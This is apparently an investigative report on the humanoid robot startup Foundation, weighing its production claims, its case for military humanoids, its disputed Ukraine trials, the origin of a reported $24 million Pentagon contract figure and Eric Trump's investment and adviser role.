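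Foundation had been working from a manufacturing cell next to its design studio in San Francisco when Pathak told Jain in July 2026 that it would open a factory in October with the capacity to build 5,000 Phantoms a year. He said the company would start building another factory early in 2027, with a capacity of 50,000 a year.

Even under the July plan, the company could not have made 10,000 robots in 2026. A factory that opened at the start of October and ran at full capacity immediately would have made 1,250 by the end of the year.

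There is no sign that the factory opened on time. In late November, Antipov reported that series production of the MK-2 would begin in California in early 2027. Foundation Future Industries did not mention a new plant in its December press release, although an opening would have been good news in a difficult month. It said engineers were still working on the "production and deployment roadmap". A new director, Richie Mathews, said the board's priorities included building confidence with vendors and suppliers.

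Foundation was due to start building the larger factory in 2027, so it has not missed that date. But in December, the board had not yet finished the company's financial plan for the year.

### What AMD agreed to

On 23 July 2026, Foundation announced a partnership with the American chipmaker AMD. Foundation plans to use AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processors in the MK-2, and Jain reports that the two companies will jointly develop autonomous robots for industry and the military. The Next Web (2026) reports that AMD agreed to supply the computing.

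The companies did not disclose the deal's value. They have not announced a minimum chip order, an investment by AMD or a purchase of robots, though the unpublished terms could include any of these. The announcement is therefore evidence that Foundation has chosen a processor and found a supplier, but it has little bearing on whether the company can pay for a factory or find customers to rent 10,000 robots.

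AMD had its own reason to publicise the partnership. The X100 was among the products it launched that day, according to its *AAI 2026* (2026). Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC, open software* lists Foundation among several robotics collaborators that AMD named, including established manufacturers such as ABB and Universal Robots. The claim about AMD is still better supported than the one about General Motors, because AMD publicly acknowledges the relationship.

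### What rivals shipped

Other companies shipped humanoids in the thousands in 2026. According to Counterpoint Research figures cited by the industry index HumanoidMegaHub, more than 16,000 were shipped worldwide in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000. AgiBot led the market with a 28.8% share. If that share refers to the third quarter, AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots in those three months, more than 20 times Foundation's reported output for the whole year.

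These numbers show that a manufacturer can build humanoids in volume, but they are weaker evidence that humanoids are worth their cost in factories. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot may justify its cost by attracting visitors.

Pathak told Asplund he was not worried about Chinese makers in the near term, because American politics would keep their robots out. Foundation's American rivals have been slower. Tesla's Optimus is due to ship in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, was still preparing for large-scale production in October 2026, as Pearl (2026) reported in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*.

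## The case for sending humanoids to war, and the tests so far

In 2024 Foundation pitched its robots for factories and warehouses. It turned to defence during 2025, and the change led at least two employees to resign, according to an unnamed former employee quoted by Focal News. "Nobody was comfortable with it," the former employee said, which is probably an exaggeration, since one of the founders is a former Marine. But two resignations would have been noticeable in a company of about 40 people.

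Foundation acquired military research contracts with Boardwalk Robotics in 2024, before it began presenting itself as a defence company in 2025. NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers* reports that Foundation was seeking contracts with the Department of Defense for a robot that Pathak called a "first line of defense". The robots would first scout and take part in defensive operations, and later versions might carry weapons in attacks or dispose of bombs. Pathak also proposed using them to bring soldiers weapons and gear and to explore caves ahead of them, according to NextGen Defense.

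NextGen Defense writes that all 50,000 Phantoms planned by the end of 2027 were for the US military, but 50,000 was probably the target for all customers combined.

### First through the door

Pathak's favourite example is a building with armed people inside. Doorways and stairs force soldiers into narrow spaces where a defender can wait for them. He told the BBC in June 2026 that a robot could go in first (Hiru News reprinted the report). He wants that robot to be armed, because defenders have no reason to show themselves to a harmless machine. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him from a 2025 interview: "So you have to be first body and deadly."

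The human shape matters more here than in most of Foundation's other examples. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said humanoids could have an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots in modern cities, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. She noted that the stairwells, ladders, basements and corridors in these cities were designed for human movement. Pathak adds that a robot with hands could use the tools and weapons armies already own.

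Today's robots are far from able to do this. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, which advises on humanoids and runs a marketplace for them, told the BBC that commercial models can barely pack boxes in a warehouse, "let alone open a door". His business depends on interest in humanoids, so his doubts carry some weight. He also said that four-legged robots cross terrain faster and more efficiently than humanoids.

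Robert Griffin builds humanoids at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), the laboratory Boardwalk came from. He sees value in using them to keep soldiers out of danger. But he said people assume that robots with a human form have human abilities, when the software cannot yet cope with "open-ended uncertainty". He gave the example of a robot leaping in through a window, which would have to handle a sill of any height, a rough landing and an unmapped room within moments.

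The way Foundation trains the Phantom helps explain the difficulty. Its control system, Cortex, combines two AI models. Foundation trains the "reasoning model" on video, images and text showing examples of a particular task. This model interprets a goal, such as mapping the inside of a building, and draws up a plan. The "world model" learns from internet videos and from the robot's own handling of objects, which is why the BBC's reporter found the robot playing with children's blocks. It predicts how the surroundings will respond to each movement. But a defender will try to do something that was not in the examples. Griffin said soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

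Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the market expects far more than the technology can provide, and that the gap is "a decade or even more". Pathak's own forecast was similar in 2025, when he told NewsNation that within ten years armies would send humanoids into active battlefields first, with human soldiers following only if necessary. By May 2026, Foundation was aiming to have robots on the front line with the US military in 12 to 18 months. The company has shown nothing publicly that explains such a large change.

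Short battery life matters a lot on a long supply run, but less in a building search if a vehicle drops the robot at the door. Falls are a problem on any mission, and the MK-1 could not get up after one. Foundation promised that the waterproof MK-2 would be able to get up and would run for about six hours. Griffin said six hours would be "very impressive", since power is a problem for every humanoid maker.

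Cost is a more lasting objection, because the first robot through the door is meant to draw enemy fire. Pathak says the government pays $300,000 for a reconnaissance model, so losing ten would cost $3 million. An army might gladly pay that to save ten soldiers, but it would be less willing if a small drone flown through a window could find the same gunman. The objection would mostly disappear if Foundation reached its long-term goal of less than $20,000 per robot.

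### Fewer dead soldiers and bystanders

LeBlanc told *TIME* that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers", as quoted in eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. If a robot can do a dangerous job as well as a soldier, it is hard to justify sending the soldier. Critics doubt that a humanoid can do the job, or that it is the best robot for it, but very few dispute the principle.

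Pathak extends the argument to civilians. According to Tangermann, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that once robots can reason and adapt, an army could send humanoids into a building to find one target "instead of dropping a bomb". Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem* that Pathak made a related point to Euronews, asking why anyone who wanted to "wreak havoc" would send a group of humanoids.

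Pathak is right that a humanoid would be a poor choice for mass destruction, but an armed one could still shoot the wrong person. Unlike a bomb, whose blast reaches everyone nearby, it would kill bystanders by mistaking them for fighters. If a cardboard box can hide a soldier from an AI system, there is little reason to trust such a system to recognise a frightened civilian in a dark room.

Foundation's plans for the front line also fit badly with this argument. Semafor reported in April 2026 that the company intended to deploy its robots where they could not reach civilians. That limit is sensible for an unproven weapon, but it leaves no bystanders for the robots to save. They could reduce civilian deaths only in towns and cities, where their mistakes would be most dangerous.

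Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, objects to autonomous weapons of any shape. She told the BBC that they dehumanise conflict, make it easier to go to war and make it less clear who is accountable. She finds humanoids "extra worrying" because people may get used to friendly ones in shops and homes and fail to recognise a dangerous one.

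### Deterrence

Pathak's third argument is that enough robots would prevent wars. He said in 2025 that if the United States had 100,000 robots that it could "just demonstrate working", many wars would end before they started.

Such a fleet would cost $30 billion at $300,000 per robot. At its reported production rate for 2026, Foundation would need more than 500 years to build it. Even the larger of its two planned factories would take two years.

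A second version of the argument conflicts with Pathak's. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing* reports that Foundation believes widespread use of humanoids could cancel out either side's tactical advantage, much as nuclear weapons do. That requires both sides to have robots, whereas Pathak's version requires the United States to be clearly ahead. He has said he wants to supply it with robots "better than anything China has".

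The nuclear comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because a country that starts a war may lose its cities, but a country that attacks with humanoids may lose only the robots, at least at first. In *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, Koetsier raised the possibility that armed humanoids would make it easier to start a conflict, which is also van Rooijen's concern.

A country with no soldiers to lose can make more believable threats, as Pathak could reply, but it would also be more tempted to attack. Whether robots deter war depends on which effect is stronger, and there is little evidence either way. Russia and Ukraine have fought with huge numbers of drones and neither has backed down, but they built up those fleets after the full-scale invasion had begun, so the war is a poor test of whether robots can prevent one.

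### Competition with China

Pathak argues that China is developing humanoid soldiers and that the West must keep up. In 2025 he told NewsNation that the United States was about level with China in research but behind in manufacturing. He also thinks it is dangerous that more American companies are not doing what Foundation does.

His concern about manufacturing is well founded, since China's AgiBot ships far more humanoids than Foundation builds. It is less clear how much this matters in a war. The Next Web reports that China has publicly funded military robotics projects, but that the extent of its trials is unknown. Fankhauser told the BBC it was "fanciful" to think China could fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan broke out now. He pointed out that the impressive Chinese displays took place in controlled settings, but said things might be different in five or ten years.

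If useful humanoid soldiers are ten years away, the United States has a reason to pay for research now but little reason to rush robots to the front. The US Army appears to be taking roughly that approach. Fankhauser says the Army is running a contest for humanoids that could eventually support soldiers in many tasks. Van Rooijen would prefer international rules to slow the race down. Such rules would also have to bind China, and Pathak argues on the assumption that they would not.

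### What wheels and tracks already do

The war in Ukraine is Foundation's best evidence that armies want robots. After a visit there, LeBlanc called it "a full-scale war of robots" in which people only provide support, according to Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*. But the ground robots used there are vehicles on wheels or tracks, which is the best evidence Foundation's critics have that the robots need not be humanoid.

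Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, 3.3 times the number in January, according to defence ministry figures in Livingstone (2026), *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. That is about 800 missions a day and implies roughly 7,600 in January, which agrees with the figure of more than 7,000 that eWeek takes from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's organisation for developing and testing defence technology. The robots are in routine use on a large scale, although the ministry counted missions, and not every mission is a successful delivery.

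Pathak says the MK-1 has proved it can do supply runs too, but a low vehicle doesn't fall over as easily as a two-legged robot. A humanoid would need a clear advantage to replace machines that Ukrainian soldiers already use in such numbers.

Ground vehicles have begun to lead attacks as well. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, in which these vehicles broke through enemy lines and cleared the way for infantry. Lisunova's opinion article *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive* (2026) describes heavy drones carrying ground robots 15 to 20 kilometres behind Russian positions. From there the robots can attack supply lines and dugouts, and Russian soldiers can surrender to them. In open country, then, Ukraine already uses ground vehicles, not humanoids, as the "first body in".

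Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that making a robot look human is complex and expensive, while Ukraine has shown the need to adapt rapidly and manufacture "quickly and cheaply". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace human forces before humanoids do. The Next Web quotes both.

The best reply to Sisson and Walsh comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. In September 2026 he launched an initiative called the Army of Robots to develop humanoid and other ground robots for front-line work that is too complicated for existing vehicles. He gave the project six months to achieve something in combat with a "humanoid-like" machine. He wants robots to be carrying out the most dangerous parts of an attack, with no soldiers beside them, by September 2027.

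Fedorov knows what Ukraine's existing robots can do, so his interest suggests that they leave a gap. But he illustrated his plan with an AI-generated video that showed crab-like robots as well as humanoids. Livingstone notes that most of these designs, including the humanoids, are not yet used in combat in Ukraine.

### Who would decide to fire

Foundation's official position is that a person would make the final decision to use a weapon. In 2025 Pathak told NewsNation that AI would flag targets, plan routes and calculate trajectories, while humans would make that decision. In the same interview he predicted that warfare on land, at sea and in the air would become autonomous.

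His later statements include exceptions. In May 2026 he said that a person would still have to confirm some armed uses, but that in certain urgent situations the robots would have to decide entirely by themselves, according to The Next Web, citing CNBC. In June he told the BBC that humans should approve any lethal force in advance, except where firing autonomously might prevent a catastrophe. The BBC also paraphrased him as saying that human approval was "less critical" in some situations. Yet in late November InternetUA reported, without mentioning these exceptions, that the company supports military use provided a person keeps the final decision on force.

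The exceptions matter because urgent situations are common in combat. A robot that meets an armed man on a staircase has a second or two to react. If that counts as urgent, the exceptions cover the job Pathak most wants an armed humanoid to do.

Livingstone reports that Ukraine's ground robots almost always have a human operator, who usually controls them through the satellite internet service Starlink. But basements and thick walls block radio signals, and an enemy can jam them. A robot that has lost contact must either hold its fire, which leaves it defenceless, or decide for itself whether to shoot. Foundation has not said publicly which its robots would do.

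According to Defense Mirror, the company promises to follow Pentagon rules that require a person to authorise an automated system before it attacks a target. The written policy, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is looser. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require human approval of every shot. With some exceptions, weapons that select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Pathak's urgent cases would therefore not automatically break the policy, though a robot designed for them would probably need that approval.

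### When the robots might carry weapons

In July 2026 Pathak told *WIRED* that Foundation planned to unveil something related to arming its robots "in the next couple of months", according to Dellinger. The same month he told Euronews that he expected to begin testing weapons options "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. The statements are compatible because a company can show a design before testing it.

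There is no sign that the unveiling took place. When Foundation launched the MK-2 in November, InternetUA reported that the company's defence work focused on logistics. Armed versions remained possible if the US military asked for them.

The MK-1 would have struggled with a weapon anyway. In *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company*, Levytska (2026) wrote in March that it could operate pistols, shotguns and M-16 rifles. But in June the BBC saw a robot with weak hands and no proper wrists, and Pathak said the next set of hands would have wrists to help it fire weapons. Griffin considered it an open question whether Foundation could build hands that could handle a weapon made for a person.

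In 2022 several other robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to support the weaponisation of their general-purpose robots and called on the rest of the industry to do the same, according to an item on Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* page. NewsNation describes Foundation as "breaking ranks" with these companies. Foundation did not exist in 2022, so it has not broken a promise of its own. The pledge is voluntary and binds only the companies that made it, so a newcomer could ignore it without penalty.

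### Two robots for Ukraine

Foundation bases its claim to battlefield experience on two MK-1 robots that it said it sent to Ukraine in February 2026. Campbell's *TIME* article brought the story to a wide audience in March, and many outlets repeated it. The company changed its account as the year went on.

| 2026 | Foundation's account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March | It handed over two robots in February, at first for front-line reconnaissance | Levytska, citing *TIME* |
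| April | Tests in Ukraine have begun | Semafor |
| May | Tests with Ukrainian officials proved that the robots can pick up supplies | The Next Web, citing CNBC |
| June | Ukraine's military is testing two robots, and weaponisation is part of the testing | Hiru News, reprinting the BBC |
| July | Logistics trials have taken place, and weapons tests could start in 2027 | Politis, citing Euronews |
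| September | The robots have helped to move larger objects in Ukraine | Tangermann, citing the *Wall Street Journal* |

Pathak's June and July accounts are hard to reconcile. In June he suggested that weaponisation was already part of the tests, but in July he said he expected weapons testing to begin the following year. He may have meant in June that the two sides were discussing weapons.

On 14 November, Focal News published a much more serious challenge. The journalist Craig Smith, who had travelled with Foundation's team, said "they never crossed the border". Brave1 confirmed that no demonstrations had taken place. LeBlanc then qualified his account in an email, saying he had not wanted to imply that "we'd actually delivered a demo".

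Focal News does not identify the original reporting behind these statements, and their exact wording matters. Smith's "they" could mean the robots or the whole team. LeBlanc reportedly visited Ukraine, so either Smith meant the robots or LeBlanc went on a different trip. In the email, LeBlanc concedes that there was no demonstration but leaves open whether the robots entered the country. Brave1's statement may also be incomplete, because a Ukrainian unit might have tried the robots without going through Brave1.

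That last possibility is unlikely. Foundation had said that it conducted the tests with Ukrainian officials, and Brave1 is the official body one would expect to know about them. Neither the BBC nor The Next Web names a Ukrainian unit that used the robots. LeBlanc's email also carries more weight than an outsider's denial, because he was still Foundation's president when Focal News published it and had a strong reason to defend the company's account.

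On this evidence, Foundation probably did not demonstrate its robots in Ukraine, and the robots may never have entered the country. A dated video, a customs document or a statement from a Ukrainian unit would settle the matter, and the company could presumably supply one if the tests took place. Foundation has given no detailed public rebuttal.

InternetUA repeated the challenged claim ten days after the Focal News article, reporting that trials in Ukraine had shown the need for stronger joints, longer battery life and a robot that can get up after a fall, and that Foundation had designed the MK-2 accordingly. These improvements exist on paper, but they aren't evidence of a trial in Ukraine, because the BBC's reporter noticed the missing battery and the trouble with falls during a single visit to San Francisco.

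If the tests did not happen, the MK-1 has no known record in a war zone. Pathak told the *Wall Street Journal* that Foundation had rolled out about ten robots by September, including some "deployments with the Air Force". He told the BBC that the company's work with the US military was limited to handling weapons, not firing them.

### The mortar demonstration

Foundation has also shown the MK-1 loading mortar shells. A mortar is a short tube that fires shells in a high arc. Soldiers load the common type by dropping each shell into the muzzle, and a trained crew can fire several a minute. During a visit in July 2026, the robot failed to complete the task in 15 minutes, according to Focal News.

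The robot's failure that afternoon does not prove that it can never load the shells. Prototypes often fail in front of visitors, and Focal News does not say what went wrong. But loading is much easier than anything the robot would face inside a defended building, because the tube stays still, the shells are all alike, and the robot can repeat the same movement each time. The task resembles the Phantom's work at the car plant.

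Scott Patterson, who served 11 years in the Marines and now runs a robotics company that does laundry, watched a video of the demonstration. "You don't need a humanoid robot for that," he said. "You just make an auto turret." An automatic turret would have a loading mechanism for one kind of shell and wouldn't have to balance on legs or control fingers.

Foundation's best answer is that a humanoid could unload the truck, carry the shells to the mortar and load it, while a turret can only shoot. That would be of some use to a small unit short of people. But one robot would have to do all three jobs reliably, and in July the MK-1 could not finish one of them.

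## Where the $24 million in Pentagon contracts comes from

Focal News reports that federal spending records contain no $24 million Pentagon contract with Foundation. They list four contracts worth $3.22 million in total, all held by Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. The Navy awarded a contract of about $24 million to IHMC, the non-profit laboratory Boardwalk came from. News outlets began reporting in April 2026 that Foundation had won $24 million from the Pentagon, which is more than the roughly $21 million it had reportedly raised from investors. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the deal corrupt because of Eric Trump's role at the company.

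### How SBIR works

Some of Boardwalk's contracts came from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme through which US government agencies pay small firms for research. Agencies publish descriptions of problems, and firms compete with proposals for solving them. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, applicants must be for-profit businesses with fewer than 500 employees and at least 51% American ownership. Foundation is small enough to qualify, but the ownership rule could be an obstacle if South Korea's Base Group wanted a majority stake.

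Phase I pays a firm to find out whether its idea could work. Phase II pays for further research and development, often including a prototype. The U.S. Army's *Army awards nearly $9M to small businesses* describes a funding round in which six firms received Phase I contracts of up to $250,000 and five received Phase II contracts of up to $1.7 million.

According to HigherGov's *Safe Falling and Failing For Humanoid Robots* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, usually only firms that have won a Phase I award can apply for Phase II. "Direct to Phase II" topics are the exception, and are open to firms that can show they have already done equivalent work. The Air Force capped these awards at $2 million in 2026.

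The programme was open in 2026, and the Air Force used it to invite proposals, due by 22 July, for managing a fleet of humanoid robots in aircraft maintenance. On 1 December it awarded Asylon Robotics $1,999,698 for an 18-month project to do this work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026). Asylon will connect Digit, a humanoid made by Agility, to the software that already controls Asylon's drones and four-legged robots at a maintenance complex in Georgia. The goal is for one person to supervise at least five robots.

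In another topic with the same deadline, the Air Force asked for research into how humanoids can fall safely, so the MK-1's trouble with falls is not unique to Foundation.

### Why Phase III needs no new competition

Phase III work derives from an earlier SBIR project, but the agency pays for it from other parts of its budget. The agency can give the work directly to the firm because the earlier SBIR competition satisfies the legal requirement to compete the contract, as The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* explains. For example, an Army office that had paid for a prototype supply robot could hire the same firm to develop it further without inviting rivals to bid.

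The Next Web reports that Foundation's contracts include a Phase III designation, which it says "qualifies Foundation as an approved military vendor". That overstates the designation, which applies to a particular piece of work and does not certify the company or its other products. For example, a Phase III contract for a supply robot would not show whether the same firm's armed humanoid was safe, or require any other agency to buy the humanoid.

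Agencies can use Phase III contracts to buy finished products or to pay for more development, so the designation doesn't show that anyone has ordered robots. Asylon, for example, won a $2.34 million Phase III contract in July 2026 to advance its aircraft inspection technology, according to SBCC's *Innovative Small Business Asylon Robotics Advances Air Force Aircraft Inspection Modernization* (2026). The Next Web describes Foundation's $24 million as research funding, not a production order. Pathak says the government pays $300,000 per robot, and at that price $24 million would buy 80 Phantoms.

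The advertised value of a contract can also be much higher than what the government has promised to pay. A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it, while the obligated amount is what it has legally committed so far. Defense Daily reports that the drone maker Firestorm Labs received a Phase III contract with a ceiling of $100 million. Firestorm could accurately call this a $100 million contract, although the award notice lists $5,000 in research funds.

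Official notices can identify the earlier work behind a Phase III award. The U.S. Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named the SBIR topics behind the Navy's $43 million Phase III order with Shipcom Federal Solutions in its notice of the order. Neither The Next Web nor The Deep Dive gives a contract number or an earlier project for Foundation's Phase III designation. The earlier project was most likely one of Boardwalk's, because Foundation has no known SBIR history.

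### What came with Boardwalk

Boardwalk, which Foundation bought in 2024, had been working on humanoids for the military since at least 2020. Like IHMC, it was based in Pensacola, Florida.

That October the Army gave Boardwalk $111,359 for a Phase I study of a humanoid called SupplyBot, according to Inknowvation's *SupplyBot*. The robot was supposed to carry supplies to soldiers where ground vehicles cannot go. Boardwalk proposed that it would climb rocky hills and ladders, open doors and crawl through windows on its own. The project ended in October 2021, and the record lists no Phase II. Foundation now makes a similar case for the Phantom, so part of its military pitch predates the company.

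Boardwalk's next documented award came from NASA, not the Pentagon. NASA paid $156,499 for a Phase I project that ran from July 2023 to February 2024, according to the official award record, *Handler*. Boardwalk proposed software that would recognise the objects around a robot, build a digital copy of the scene and work out how to grasp each item. It would use a library of templates showing where to grip an object and how to move it.

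Both projects had finished before Foundation existed, but the company could still use the technology, the staff's experience and perhaps a route to Phase III work.

The Next Web also reports that Foundation inherited an Air Force SBIR award of about $1.8 million. It does not give the date or phase, but the award was probably Phase II, since the amount is far above a normal Phase I award and close to the Phase II limit. This is the most valuable Boardwalk contract that any outlet has described individually.

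The Army and Air Force awards total about $1.9 million. If they are among the four contracts that Focal News counted, the other two are worth about $1.3 million. If the NASA award is also among the four, the one remaining contract is worth about $1.15 million. Focal News does not list the contracts, so it is unclear which agencies signed the rest or whether any of them are for Phase III work.

### The awards by date

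The awards below are the ones with a known recipient, agency and value. The source for the Air Force award is a report by The Next Web, while the other three appear in award databases.

| Start | Recipient | Agency | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Boardwalk | Army | SBIR Phase I, supply robot | $111,359 |
| July 2023 | Boardwalk | NASA | SBIR Phase I, grasping software | $156,499 |
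| Unknown, before Foundation bought Boardwalk | Boardwalk | Air Force | SBIR, phase not reported | about $1.8 million |
| August 2025 | IHMC | Navy | Humanoid for urban outdoor use | up to $24,817,299 |

All four predate March 2026, when, according to The Deep Dive, *TIME* described Eric Trump as an investor and newly appointed adviser. He may have invested earlier, but Boardwalk won its awards in the table before Foundation owned it, so those awards predate his involvement.

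### IHMC's Navy contract

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science and technology for the Navy and Marine Corps, signed the contract with IHMC in August 2025. The contract, number N0001425C2410, is for a project called "SquadBot V3: High Performance Humanoid for Urban Outdoor Operations", according to HigherGov. It was due to run until 20 August 2026. The Navy covers IHMC's costs but pays no profit.

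This award cannot be the Phase III contract that The Next Web and The Deep Dive mention. The Navy awarded it through full and open competition, which Phase III contracts are meant to avoid. HigherGov's *Florida Institute For Human & Machine Cognition* also lists IHMC as a tax-exempt corporation, so IHMC could not have won the earlier SBIR awards that a Phase III contract must build on.

Even so, the subject is very close to what Foundation offers the military. A humanoid for city streets could easily be mistaken for the Phantom in a short news report, especially since Focal News describes IHMC as Boardwalk's research partner.

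### From $10 million to $24 million

De Boer writes in the undated article *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* that the company had secured $10 million in defence contracts.

eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reported on 26 February 2026 that Foundation had "at least $18 million" in contracts with the Army, Air Force and Navy for research, logistics and equipment manufacturing. The figure had risen to $24 million by 3 April, when Semafor wrote that Foundation had "recently inked" a deal of that size.

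The reports then disagreed about what the $24 million was. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presents it as one new contract. The Next Web describes several research contracts with three services, some of them inherited with Boardwalk, and The Deep Dive also interprets the figure as a combined total. In September, Tangermann again called it a recently signed contract, which could make readers think there was a second one. Wilkins wrote in November that the contract reportedly resulted from the Boardwalk purchase.

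The $18 million figure is the hardest of these to dismiss. According to eWeek, it comes from the local television station NBC Bay Area, which reviewed federal contracting data. Focal News also relied on federal records but found less than a fifth as much. The two newsrooms probably counted different things.

### What could reconcile the numbers

Foundation does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $24 million. Without one, the most likely explanation is that somebody counted IHMC's contract as Foundation's. The amount matches if one drops the $817,299, and the subject and the partnership with Boardwalk also match. This would also explain why Focal News could not find the contract under Foundation's name.

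IHMC's contract only partly matches the reports, because it is with the Navy alone and most reports mention three services. Boardwalk's awards from the Army and Air Force could account for the other two, but adding Boardwalk's $3.22 million to the full value of IHMC's contract gives about $28 million, not $24 million.

IHMC may have hired Boardwalk as a subcontractor, which would be a more favourable explanation for Foundation. The main entry in the federal records would then still name IHMC. Agility is in a similar position in Georgia, where it supplies the humanoid but the Air Force's contract is with Asylon. Agility could fairly say it is taking part in an Air Force project, but not that it has won the $2 million.

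HigherGov lists a subcontracting plan for IHMC's contract. Such plans are usual in large contracts with organisations that are not small businesses, so the plan is weak evidence that Boardwalk has a share.

A subcontract would also have to be very large. If Boardwalk's own contracts supplied $3.22 million, it would need another $20.8 million from IHMC to reach $24 million. That is 84% of IHMC's contract, an implausible share for IHMC to subcontract after winning the competition itself. Reaching $18 million would take about 60%. Reaching $10 million would take only 27%, which is believable if de Boer's article appeared after the Navy signed the contract in August 2025.

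Contract ceilings might also explain some of the difference. Focal News does not specify whether its $3.22 million is the amount obligated or the most the government could pay. But for Boardwalk's four contracts to be worth $24 million, their combined ceiling would have to be more than seven times that total. Phase I and Phase II awards are too small for this. Only a Phase III contract, which can have a very high ceiling, as Firestorm's does, could largely justify the company's figure.

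A delay in the records is not a good explanation. The government withholds data on Defense Department contracts for 90 days, but Focal News published its article more than seven months after Semafor reported the deal. A classified contract might never appear in the records, but a company would be unlikely to discuss one on television.

IHMC's contract probably makes up most of the $24 million, and Foundation probably has at most a share of the work. NBC Bay Area's figure of $18 million may be what the Navy had obligated to IHMC by then, while later reports may have used the contract's maximum value. The payment history of contract N0001425C2410 would show whether that is right.

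Whether the rise from $18 million to $24 million was real affects how one judges Eric Trump's involvement. If it was, Foundation won about $6 million in new military contracts at roughly the time his role became public. If the increase came only from counting IHMC's contract differently, the Navy awarded that contract about seven months before *TIME* reported his role, and to an organisation that Foundation does not own.

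## Eric Trump's investment and role, and the conflict-of-interest dispute

Eric Trump owns a stake in Foundation and has been its chief strategy adviser since about March 2026. Jain reported in July, citing the company, that Eric Trump had been an investor since early that year. A spokesperson had already told CNBC that he invested before he became an adviser, according to eWeek.

### When he joined and what he owns

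Campbell's article in *TIME* appears to be the first public mention of either connection. The magazine wrote that it "can reveal" that Eric Trump was an investor and "newly appointed chief strategic adviser", so its editors evidently knew of no earlier report. The Independent's Ugandan reprint, *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), contains the same passage. The print issue of *TIME* is dated 23 March, but the article was online by 11 March, when a blog post, *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026), quoted its opening.

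If the company's date is right, Eric Trump went from investor to adviser in at most ten weeks. Many people learned of the role only in late May, at least 11 weeks after he took it, when CNBC covered the company and The Next Web wrote that he had "recently joined".

Stenlund (2026), however, in *Uppgifter*, a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, calls him one of the company's early investors. This suggests he invested before 2026, since Foundation raised its first money in 2024 and more in early 2025. The description may just be imprecise, but if he did invest in 2024 or 2025, he may already have had a stake when the Navy signed its contract with IHMC in August 2025. Foundation's shareholder records would show when he invested.

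The size of Eric Trump's stake, the price he paid for it, and whether Foundation pays him for his advice do not appear to be public. As a private company, Foundation does not have to publish a list of its shareholders. Its reported total funding of roughly $21 million did not rise in 2026, so either his investment was small or that total leaves it out.

The size of Eric Trump's investment determines how much he would gain from a government contract. At the unconfirmed valuation of more than $3 billion that Foundation sought in 2026, a 1% stake would be worth more than $30 million on paper. The company later ran short of cash, so that stake could now be worth very little.

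### What the adviser does

Most public descriptions of Eric Trump's job concern what he does not do. Stenlund reports that, according to his spokesperson, Trump takes no part in Foundation's operations or in negotiations over government contracts. LeBlanc, then Foundation's president, denied that Trump had helped win contracts and said that he himself had been responsible for the company's deals.

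These denials differ in scope. The spokesperson's statement does not rule out that an adviser introduced the company to an official and left before anyone discussed a contract. LeBlanc's statement does rule that out if the introduction led to an award. LeBlanc was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in defending contracts he said he had won.

Eric Trump is executive vice president of the Trump Organization, the family's property and licensing business, and is not known for any work in robotics or weapons. If he stays out of Foundation's operations and contract talks, he could still help with publicity, fundraising and introductions, though only the publicity is on record.

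### The Fox Business interview

Eric Trump and Pathak appeared together on *Mornings with Maria*, a Fox Business programme, on 23 April 2026. The host, Maria Bartiromo, asked Trump what had attracted him to the company. He said he wanted the United States to win the race with China to build robots, and compared this with his early investment in cryptocurrency, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site.

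Eric Trump had seen the robots in person. He said they "fist bump you and they high five you" and follow commands, and predicted that they would change industry, the military and hospitality. "We are America First," he said. "We have to win this race." "America First" is his father's slogan, and using it presented a purchase from Foundation as support for the president's policy.

Pathak argued for the robots' military use, according to Fox Business. He said China was developing autonomous machines for land and air, and that the United States was competitive in the air and the contract would help it prepare for war on the ground. "You cannot build a utopia and then not defend it," he said. He also mentioned construction and disaster relief as possible uses, and promised that the next Phantom would be the strongest humanoid in the world.

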